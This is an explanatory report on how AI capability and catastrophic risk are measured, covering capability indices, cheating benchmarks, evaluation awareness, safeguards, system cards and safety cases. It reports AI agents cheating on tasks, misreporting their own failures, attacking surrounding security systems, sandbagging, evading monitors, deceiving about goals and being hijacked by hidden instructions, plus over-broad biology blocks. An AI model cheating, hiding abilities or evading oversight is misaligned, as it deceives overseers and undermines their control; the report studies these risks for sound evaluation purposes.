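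A benchmark that is far too hard is equally uninformative. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath. A combined scale helps because it can use old tests to separate weak models and new tests to separate strong ones. However, Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

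### What outsiders have learned from the index

The clearest finding is that progress sped up in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April of that year. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared that September. Epoch AI's newest estimates, based on its data of 1 September 2026, show that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

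The statistical test behind the April date is weak on its own. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. However, progress on METR's separate measure also accelerated in 2024, by 40% according to Epoch AI, and the faster trend has now lasted two years. That makes a real acceleration likely. Its size is less certain because reasoning models are particularly good at mathematics, which the index may weight too heavily.

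In a modest test of prediction, the trend also came close to the score of a later model. Epoch AI fitted its line to models released up to June 2026. For 3 September, the line gives 165.3, with a 90% chance that the next leading model would score between 162.0 and 170.8. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that day, and Lee gives its score as 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The match is approximate because new results shift the whole scale a little. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went from 161.1 in the earlier data to 162 in Lee's comparison.

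The index ranks models reliably when their scores are far apart. GPT-5 is about 21 points above the first version of GPT-4o, and the uncertainty is only a few points. The order of the leading models is much less clear. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, two points behind Astra, but Epoch's 90% intervals for similar models extend about three points either way. The order also depends on the subject. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but on the software engineering version it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

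*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models lead the ECI. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 ranks first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on a rival index, but that GPT-6.2 Astra leads on robotics and scientific research tasks. A customer choosing between them would learn more from a test of the skill they need than from either ranking.

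Outsiders can also use the index to estimate how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the frontier. That lag gives a rough forecast of when a capability will spread beyond its developer's control. The table shows how long open-weight models took to match each of six leading models, based on Epoch AI's September scores.

| Leading model | ECI | First open-weight model to match it | Delay |
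|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 4 months |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking (July 2025) | 7 months |
| o3 (April 2025) | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 9 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | GLM-5.1 (April 2026) | 8 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 153.1 | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 8 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 156.2 | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 5 months |

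All the open-weight models in the table come from Chinese companies. The delays are similar to the lag that Epoch AI found between Chinese and American models since 2023, which averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The last row does not show that the gap is closing, because GPT-5.4 Pro came out only a month after GPT-5.3 Codex, and no open-weight model had matched GPT-5.4 Pro by September, almost six months later. The delays are also imprecise. Kimi K3's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, a range that the frontier takes about four months to cover.

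### METR's time horizon

An ECI score of 150 has no meaning outside the index. METR measures capability in a more familiar unit, the length of a task. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

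Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same kind of curve as the ECI's, with human time in place of difficulty. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is called the 50% time horizon.

METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success. It is always shorter than the 50% horizon. For example, a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 0.7 has an 80% horizon of about one hour. A four-hour horizon therefore does not mean that people can rely on the model for half a day's work. The four hours is how long the task would take a person, and the model may finish much faster.

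Ho and colleagues checked whether their capability scores could predict METR's horizons. They fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%. GPT-5's capability score was 2.65 on the original scale, which gives a horizon of about three hours. The capability scores and the time horizon are built from different tests, but they showed similar progress up to 2025.

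Time horizons are hard to estimate when a model cheats, as GPT-5.6 Sol shows. In June 2026, METR estimated its 50% horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. Counting these attempts as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. Neither choice is clearly right, because a model that cheats has not done the task but might have been able to do it honestly. The problem is most serious for the longest tasks, because there are few of them and they largely determine where a strong model's success rate falls to 50%.

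The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Ho and colleagues cite METR's finding that horizons may have been doubling every four months since 2024, and at that rate a 24-fold increase would take about a year and a half. The ECI gives Sol a much narrower 90% interval, from 158.7 to 164.4, or about five months of progress. That interval reflects statistical uncertainty in the scores but does not account for cheating on the underlying benchmarks.

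### Scores and useful work

Neither measure shows directly whether a model can do a job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested this on work Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as data analysis, graphic design and planning research. They gave tasks in five categories to six leading models and graded the results against the standards they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

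Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on those that required judgement.

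Fable 5.1 and Astra, the top two models on the ECI in September, were also the best at this work, but neither was good enough to do it alone. Hong later tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met the employee standard. This evidence comes from one small organisation, whose staff chose and graded the tasks, but it suggests that public scores are a better guide to which model will be more useful than to whether a model can replace a person.

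The difference has several causes. Hong and colleagues note that benchmark makers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the tests. Real work also tends to require many things to go right at once. If a report must meet ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. That rises to about 60% if the model meets each requirement 95% of the time, and to about 90% if it meets each one 99% of the time. Steady gains in quality can therefore have little economic effect for years and then a large one.

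Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch now partly automates that task and has removed it from the test. The 65% average therefore leaves out work that models can already usually do.

### When a capability first existed

Public scores also cannot show when a developer first had a capability, because Epoch dates each model by its release, not its first internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of this delay. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks, though OpenAI may have been testing it for longer. Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally by 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model, and then gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity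 partners. Mythos Preview does not appear in Epoch's September data.

At the current rate of 14 ECI points a year, a six-week release delay leaves about 1.6 points of progress out of public scores, and a six-month delay leaves out seven. Open-weight models therefore lag developers' internal models by longer than the table of public releases suggests.

The trend can also be distorted if developers start releasing models sooner after building them, because public scores will then rise faster even if underlying progress has not sped up. The delay may have fallen by about five months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If all of that reduction came after April 2024, the score gains over the 16 months to GPT-5's release would reflect about 21 months of development, which would inflate the apparent rate of progress by about a third. That is too little to explain a 90% acceleration, but an outsider cannot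 correct for it precisely without knowing when each model was first in use.

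## What public scores leave out about catastrophic risk

Even a perfect measure of general capability would leave most of a model's catastrophic risk unknown. For a catastrophe to happen, the model must have the specific skills the harm requires and either use them or help someone else use them. Safeguards must also fail, and the model must have access to people or systems through which it can do serious damage. The table lists these conditions and the evidence relevant to each.

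| Link | Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | How well does the model reason, write code and use tools? | Public benchmarks |
| Dangerous capability | With the best prompts, tools and training, could it give substantial help towards a particular catastrophic harm? | Expert red teaming, laboratory trials, simulated attacks |
| Propensity | When free to choose, does it attempt harmful acts or agree to help with them? | Tests of behaviour, records of real use |
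| Safeguards | Do refusal training, filters and monitoring stop the harm? | Attempts to break them |
| Access | Who can use the model, or run and alter its weights? | Release terms, security measures |
| Exposure | How often, and in what settings, could a failure do damage? | Usage data, the defences of likely targets |

Almost all the evidence in launch tables is about general capability, so two models with the same scores can pose very different risks. A developer can make a very capable model less dangerous by limiting who uses it and monitoring what they do, while a weaker model may be more dangerous if anyone can download it and remove its safeguards.

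Even direct tests of the other links may not predict what happens in real use. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems. He says it is very difficult to ensure that results apply beyond the specific settings where researchers test a model.

### Construct validity

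A test has construct validity if it measures what its users claim it measures. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, distinguishes validity from reliability, which is the consistency of a measurement. Catastrophic risk from AI can't be observed directly, so researchers have to infer it, just as they infer a convicted person's risk of reoffending from evidence such as criminal history. A test of catastrophic risk can therefore be reliable but not valid, because it may consistently measure something else.

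Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model did better on tests someone built. Those tests can reward the wrong behaviour. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, describes one of the company's examples, a model that refuses every conversation about suicide. It would consistently score very well on a test that counts refusals, while failing people who need help.

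In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a more general validity problem. They collected dozens of models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to extract the one factor that explained most of the variation. They used this factor to give each model a capability score, which they compared with its results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. A developer could therefore improve its safety scores just by building a more capable model, then present the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing".

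If a safety benchmark has a correlation of 0.8 with capability, a straight-line fit on capability accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in scores between models. At most 36% is left for everything else, including safety work and noise.

A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. More capable models may make fewer dangerous mistakes, and a test that measures those mistakes correctly should then correlate with capability. But the correlation makes such a score weaker evidence that a developer has done effective safety work, or that safety is keeping pace with capability.

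Later tests have shown differences in safety that do not follow general capability. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared models on several severe risks and found that none did best in every category. Kimi K2 Thinking was among the top models overall but came last on manipulation, while some lower-ranked models led in particular categories. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows that general capability fits fairly well on one scale, but these results suggest that safety does not.

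More capable models can also behave worse. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, including Ren, 2026), a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, gave agents (models that act over many steps with tools) difficult tasks and opportunities to cheat. On matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less often than GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The older models found fewer opportunities and were less likely to take the ones they found. The comparison covers only five models and 69 examples. Even the older GPT-5 cheated on 95% of the tasks in the full set that involved locating a photograph.

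### Biology tests and a laboratory trial

Written tests and practical help are easiest to compare in biology. In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what seven developers had reported about their leading models. Google reported multiple-choice tests, including the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and open-ended assessments led by experts. OpenAI used longer written questions and laboratory troubleshooting problems. Anthropic reported more than ten evaluations, including a trial of how much its model could help people acquire biological weapons. Meta mentioned tests but gave no numbers, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI reported none for biology or chemistry.

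A multiple-choice test shows whether a model can recognise a correct answer. Someone working in a laboratory also has to know what to ask, carry out the instructions by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. How much a model could help a beginner depends on the beginner's main difficulty, which written questions alone cannot establish. A model that knows every answer may not help much if that difficulty is physical skill, but it could help a great deal with finding and fixing errors by acting as a patient expert adviser.

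*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks that together imitated the main steps of producing a virus. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the internet group.

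With so few successes, the trial could not exclude a fairly large effect in either direction. The 95% interval for the difference in completion rates, calculated from its standard error, runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. At the top of that range, AI would have nearly doubled the completion rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. An analysis the researchers added after the trial estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

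The trial is good evidence that a model with high scores on biology questions does not necessarily make beginners competent in the laboratory, but much weaker evidence that current models are safe. The participants used models from mid-2025, and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 16 points between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and that of GPT-6 Astra a year later. Trained biologists might also benefit more than novices, or in different ways. Laboratory trials are the most direct evidence available about practical help, but developers had already replaced the models by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026.

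### How much a score should change an estimate of danger

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model has a dangerous capability (D) after a test result (R):

P(D | R) = P(R | D) × P(D) / [P(R | D) × P(D) + P(R | not D) × P(not D)]

P(D) is the estimated probability, before the test, that the model is dangerous. How much a result changes this estimate depends on how much more likely the result is from a dangerous model than from a harmless one. The numbers in the following example are invented.

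Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could give substantial help with a biological weapon. The model then gets a high score on a general science benchmark. A dangerous model would do this 95% of the time, but so would 70% of models without the dangerous capability, because most frontier models are good at science. The new estimate is

0.95 × 0.10 / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 13%

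Now suppose that the analyst sees a direct test instead, such as a realistic trial with human participants. A dangerous model would give a positive result 80% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time:

0.80 × 0.10 / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 47%

The direct test misses dangerous models more often than the benchmark does, but a positive result is much stronger evidence that a model is dangerous, because harmless models rarely produce one.

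With the same numbers, a low score on the science benchmark would reduce the estimate to 1.8%, slightly below the 2.4% that follows from a negative direct test. General benchmarks can therefore be useful for ruling out danger, so OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 had some merit. But this helps little with the models that cause the most concern, since a new frontier model almost always scores high. The reasoning could also fail for a specialised model that is weak on general science but good at one dangerous task.

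### Public measures of propensity

Outsiders can now consult propensity benchmarks, which measure what a model tends to do, as well as capability scores. Several groups publish them, and many test for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw or shortcut instead of doing the intended task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models do this spontaneously. Reward hacking can raise a model's capability score while revealing a dangerous tendency, so a high score in a launch table may partly reflect behaviour that a propensity test would count as cheating.

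CheatBench covers ten categories of task. In one, an agent must use what is visible in a photograph to work out where it was taken. The image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. Noticing the clue does not count as cheating, but trying to read or use the file does. Among nine agents, the average cheating rate across the ten categories ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7.

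Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra cheated at nearly equal overall rates, 46% and 47%, but their rates differed widely by task. In a drawing competition, Fable 5.1 cheated in 90% of its attempts and Astra in none. On a set of tedious calculations, Astra cheated in every attempt and Fable 5.1 in 43%. A customer or regulator who saw only the overall rates would think the two models behaved alike.

Phan and colleagues deliberately left most prohibitions unstated, because people rarely list every way an employee could be dishonest. A model might reasonably conclude that it could use any file it could open, so some readers may doubt that opening a nearby file is cheating. In one case, however, Claude Opus 5 clearly understood the expectation. It was designing a protein for a staged work assessment and had failed seven times. It reasoned that it should not look at a colleague's submission, because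 using that work would misrepresent its own abilities, and then opened the file in its next command.

Propensity scores also depend on the harness and the prompt. Muse Spark 1.3's average cheating rate was 41.6% with Meta's own harness and 96.6% with a general one. Telling agents to do their own work often reduced cheating, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after such a reminder. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues changed one sentence in a chess task so that the goal was to demonstrate ability against other players rather than to beat the best chess programs.

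In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a larger public record, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It includes 17 benchmarks, all with private test items, and reports on 78 models. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of 20 models, at 0.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, according to the news site iAfrica.

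Three models appear in both sets of published results:

| Model | CheatBench, overall | Gray Swan, reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

Opus 5.5 cheated far less than the other two models on both tests, which is some evidence that the difference is real and not a quirk of one test. Cheating rates depend on how tempting the tasks are, so the drop from 47% for GPT-6 Astra on CheatBench to 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra on Gray Swan doesn't show that OpenAI reduced cheating by that much. Still, none of the three models in the table has rates that differ nearly that much between the two tests, so the newer Astra probably does cheat less on tasks of this kind.

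Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It has a commercial relationship with Nvidia, with which it developed 12 other benchmarks, but it still published poor results for Nvidia's models. Attackers who hid instructions in material that Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was processing took control of the model within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

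These rates are only indirectly connected to catastrophic risk, since an agent that looks up the location of a photograph is not necessarily willing to sabotage a power grid. But there are reasons to take small acts of cheating seriously. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive people about its goals and tried to weaken a tool for detecting such behaviour. Because Anthropic designed the experiment to encourage cheating, it shows that learning to cheat can lead to other misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. Outside the laboratory, OpenAI said reward hacking contributed to its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

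### Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance

A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently as a result. This is evaluation awareness, and it can make a propensity score misleading even when the test covers the right behaviour. Suppose, as another invented example, that a model cheats 10% of the time when it believes a task is real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate will be

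0.80 × 0% + 0.20 × 10% = 2%

The rate in real use could be up to five times as high as the test rate. Repeating the test would only make the estimate of the test rate more precise.

Phan and colleagues found that agents cheated no less often in CheatBench attempts where they expressed suspicion that someone was testing their honesty. This suggests that the high cheating rates are not simply a result of models behaving unnaturally under observation, but the comparison was not a controlled experiment. A model may have suspicions that it does not express, and an especially obvious opportunity to cheat could increase both suspicion and cheating.

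Testers can try to make the setting more realistic. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations in which a model helps with research on the safety of future models inside an AI company. These simulations are closer than a list of questions to a situation in which sabotage would matter. Testing in several settings is also important because behaviour may not carry over between them. In Anthropic's experiment, further training made the model appear well behaved in conversation, but it still misbehaved in programming tasks.

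A model that detects it is being tested might deliberately do badly on a dangerous-capability evaluation if a high score would lead its developer to restrict or retrain it. Researchers call this sandbagging. A low score could therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, that the tester failed to bring it out, or that the model hid it. Testers can try to tell which by examining the model's reasoning or by training it briefly on similar tasks, which makes hiding an ability harder. Customers who can use a model only through a developer's product usually cannot do either.

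A negative result is less reassuring if the model may be sandbagging. In the Bayesian example, a dangerous model tested positive on the direct test 80% of the time. If it deliberately failed half the tests that would otherwise have been positive, that rate would drop to 40%. A negative result would then lower the estimated probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to 6.9%, rather than to 2.4%. Ordinary benchmarks are less vulnerable to sandbagging because a high score seldom leads to restrictions.

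### Safeguards and long conversations

Safeguards are meant to prevent harm when a user tries to exploit a model's dangerous capabilities. Many safeguard tests send the model a single prompt, such as a request for dangerous instructions, and check whether it refuses. Anthropic's November 2026 paper warns that such tests miss gradual escalation. Someone who wants harmful information can begin with innocent questions, and a model that responds well to the first message may respond badly by the fifth.

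Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an example from the paper in which a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the conversation as a whole reveals an intention to target vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore has another AI model play the user and react to each answer, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point.

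The paper also recommends measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests, since a developer can lower the rate of harmful answers by making a model refuse almost everything. Even when the test conversations are good, the grading may be faulty. Anthropic notes that AI judges can overlook harmful information and may favour longer answers or models from their own developer. For example, a judge may mark a dangerous answer as safe because it begins with a warning. Anthropic uses these methods itself, so its recommendations are not independent evidence that they work. However, tests by the network equipment company Cisco support its concern about single prompts.

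Cisco found that Gemini 3 Pro and the version of Grok 4.1 Fast without extended reasoning resisted single-prompt attacks well but were much more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. With reasoning turned on, the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 88.3% to 43.5%. Cisco sells security products and has an interest in finding such weaknesses, but it tested both settings with the same model, harness and prompts. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that the reasoning setting, which developers usually present as a choice about quality or cost, can also affect safety.

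Safeguards that rarely fail on a single attempt can still be likely to fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Gray Swan reports a 2.9% chance that a single attempt to break GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards succeeds. At that rate, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives a 51% chance of at least one success in 24 independent attempts.

Real attempts to bypass a model's safeguards are not independent. An attacker may repeat a method that never works, or learn from each failure, and a developer that monitors its service may suspend the account before an attack succeeds. Even if an attack succeeds, the model's answer may not enable anyone to make a weapon. Judging that risk requires good estimates of both the model's dangerous capability and how well its safeguards hold.

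### Access and exposure

Monitoring and account suspensions work only if the developer controls access. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters and train it to stop refusing. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, argues that companies hosting such models themselves need reasonable behaviour to be built in by default. Such safeguards protect a well-meaning company from accidents and outside attackers, but they protect much less against an owner who deliberately removes them. The comparable danger for a closed model is theft of the weights, which depends on the developer's security, something benchmark tables don't cover.

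Even a rare failure will occur many times if a model is used enough. If a tester sees no failures in n independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A model that passes 1,000 runs without a failure could therefore still fail 0.3% of the time, or 3,000 times in a million uses. Most of these failures would do little damage, but a single one in a high-stakes setting may be enough to cause a catastrophe. A small safety test is therefore better for finding that a model often misbehaves than for showing that it almost never does.

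Testing a single model also leaves out how it interacts with other models and events in real use. Kasirzadeh points out that several models together might cause a catastrophe, or that one model might contribute to it through a long chain of other causes. Testing larger systems could capture more of these interactions, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR that each step from testing a model to testing a system to testing several agents introduces more sources of variation.

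## System cards, safety frameworks and risk reports

Most of what outsiders know about dangerous capabilities, safeguards and access comes from documents that developers write about their own models. Shortly before a release, staff test the new model against the thresholds in the developer's safety framework. The system card reports which thresholds the model has reached and which safeguards apply as a result. A risk report covers several models together, sometimes including unreleased ones, and presents the developer's argument about how likely they are to cause a catastrophe.

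OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches a Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Other frameworks are broadly similar. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, they also set out when to test a model and when to halt its development.

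### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had, and gave its evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026).

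Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on the new version than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test.

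The expert assessments matched the threshold's wording more closely, because Astra had to find the flaws itself. In a hardened browser, it combined several flaws so that opening a web page let it run commands on the host computer. In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

Before the final decision, OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents' attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected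 to pause the activity. At release, OpenAI limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

Besides the delays and restrictions, readers learned several things about Astra that a capability score would not show:

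- **Resistance to misuse.** Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol. The share it did not refuse was therefore 8.5% instead of 41%, before counting the separate filters that OpenAI places around the model.
- **Behaviour under temptation.** OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.
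- **A loss of visibility.** In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company disclosed that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to do badly on evaluations on purpose, it could do so undetected. It could also sometimes get sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

The last point makes the second less reassuring. OpenAI monitors a model's reasoning partly to find out why it behaved well, and a model that reveals less in its reasoning could have recognised the trap without writing that it had. OpenAI stresses that Astra evaded monitoring mostly when told to, and that it broke security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

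Outsiders still cannot check the main steps of the decision. OpenAI does not name the browser or the operating system in its post, so readers cannot judge how well protected they were or whether the evidence covers "many" critical systems. Some of this secrecy is justified because details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. The lack of a stated limit on the remaining risk is harder to excuse. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, but outsiders do not know what result would have changed that conclusion.

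OpenAI's judgement that Astra was Critical deserves more trust than its judgement that the safeguards were sufficient. The Critical label brought delays and extra costs, so OpenAI had some reason to avoid it, although the label also advertises a powerful product. Judging the safeguards sufficient allowed OpenAI to release Astra two days later, so it had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and there is less public evidence for it.

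### Claude Opus 5.5 and the two weapons thresholds

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic's decision on Opus 5.5 depends on its decision about an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms. Mythos has fewer restrictions and is reserved for vetted users. Anthropic ran tests with human participants and automated tests, including designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered virus shells would still package genetic material. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but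 not CB-2.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. On the chemical and biological tests, the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, and it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limited the new model's ability to replace scarce experts, and again found that its model reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

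This is a reasonable argument, but any mistake about Mythos 5.1 carries over to Opus 5.5. If Anthropic judged each new model mainly against the last one, a series of modest improvements could take a model past the threshold without any single step looking large. The finding is also less certain than the one for Astra, because a working attack proves that a model can attack, whereas a failed biology test may mean only that the testers did not draw out the model's full ability.

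Because Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, Anthropic released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Such safeguards can affect many legitimate users. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, but still blocks work such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. The size of the cut suggests that most of the original blocks were unnecessary. Organisations whose research is still affected can apply for verified access, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

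The card explains why Anthropic did not think Opus 5.5 was closer to CB-2 than Mythos 5.1. The launch scores alone could have misled readers about this, because Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations. The card also reports that in tests of coding and computer use without the additional production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. In long conversations, it handled biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but it handled surveillance and influence operations worse.

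Readers cannot repeat the most important biology tests, because these require a model without the safeguards in the public version. They also cannot tell whether another team would have considered the same weaknesses disqualifying. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside testers, Frontier Design and METR, but Anthropic made the final decision.

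### Safety cases

In both decisions, the developer had to judge from test results whether a release was safe enough. A safety case sets out that reasoning in full. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used them for years, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

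A test result records what a model did under certain conditions. Anyone making a safety case must also explain why those conditions resemble real use, what happens if the test was wrong, and which other protections would then prevent harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists three common kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the model cannot cause the harm, a control argument is that safeguards would stop it, and an alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to try.

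An invented example shows why the links between results matter. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model in training tries to attack an outside system. If it does, there is a 5% chance that it escapes its sandbox (the closed environment in which it runs) and a 10% chance that monitoring fails to stop it. If these failures are independent, the chance of a successful attack is

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005%

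But a model that plans an attack may also be good at hiding its plans. If monitoring always fails against such a model, the chance is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05%, or ten times as high. Separate tests of the three protections would not reveal this. A good safety case would have to justify the assumption of independence, and the finding that Astra can sometimes evade monitors would count against that assumption.

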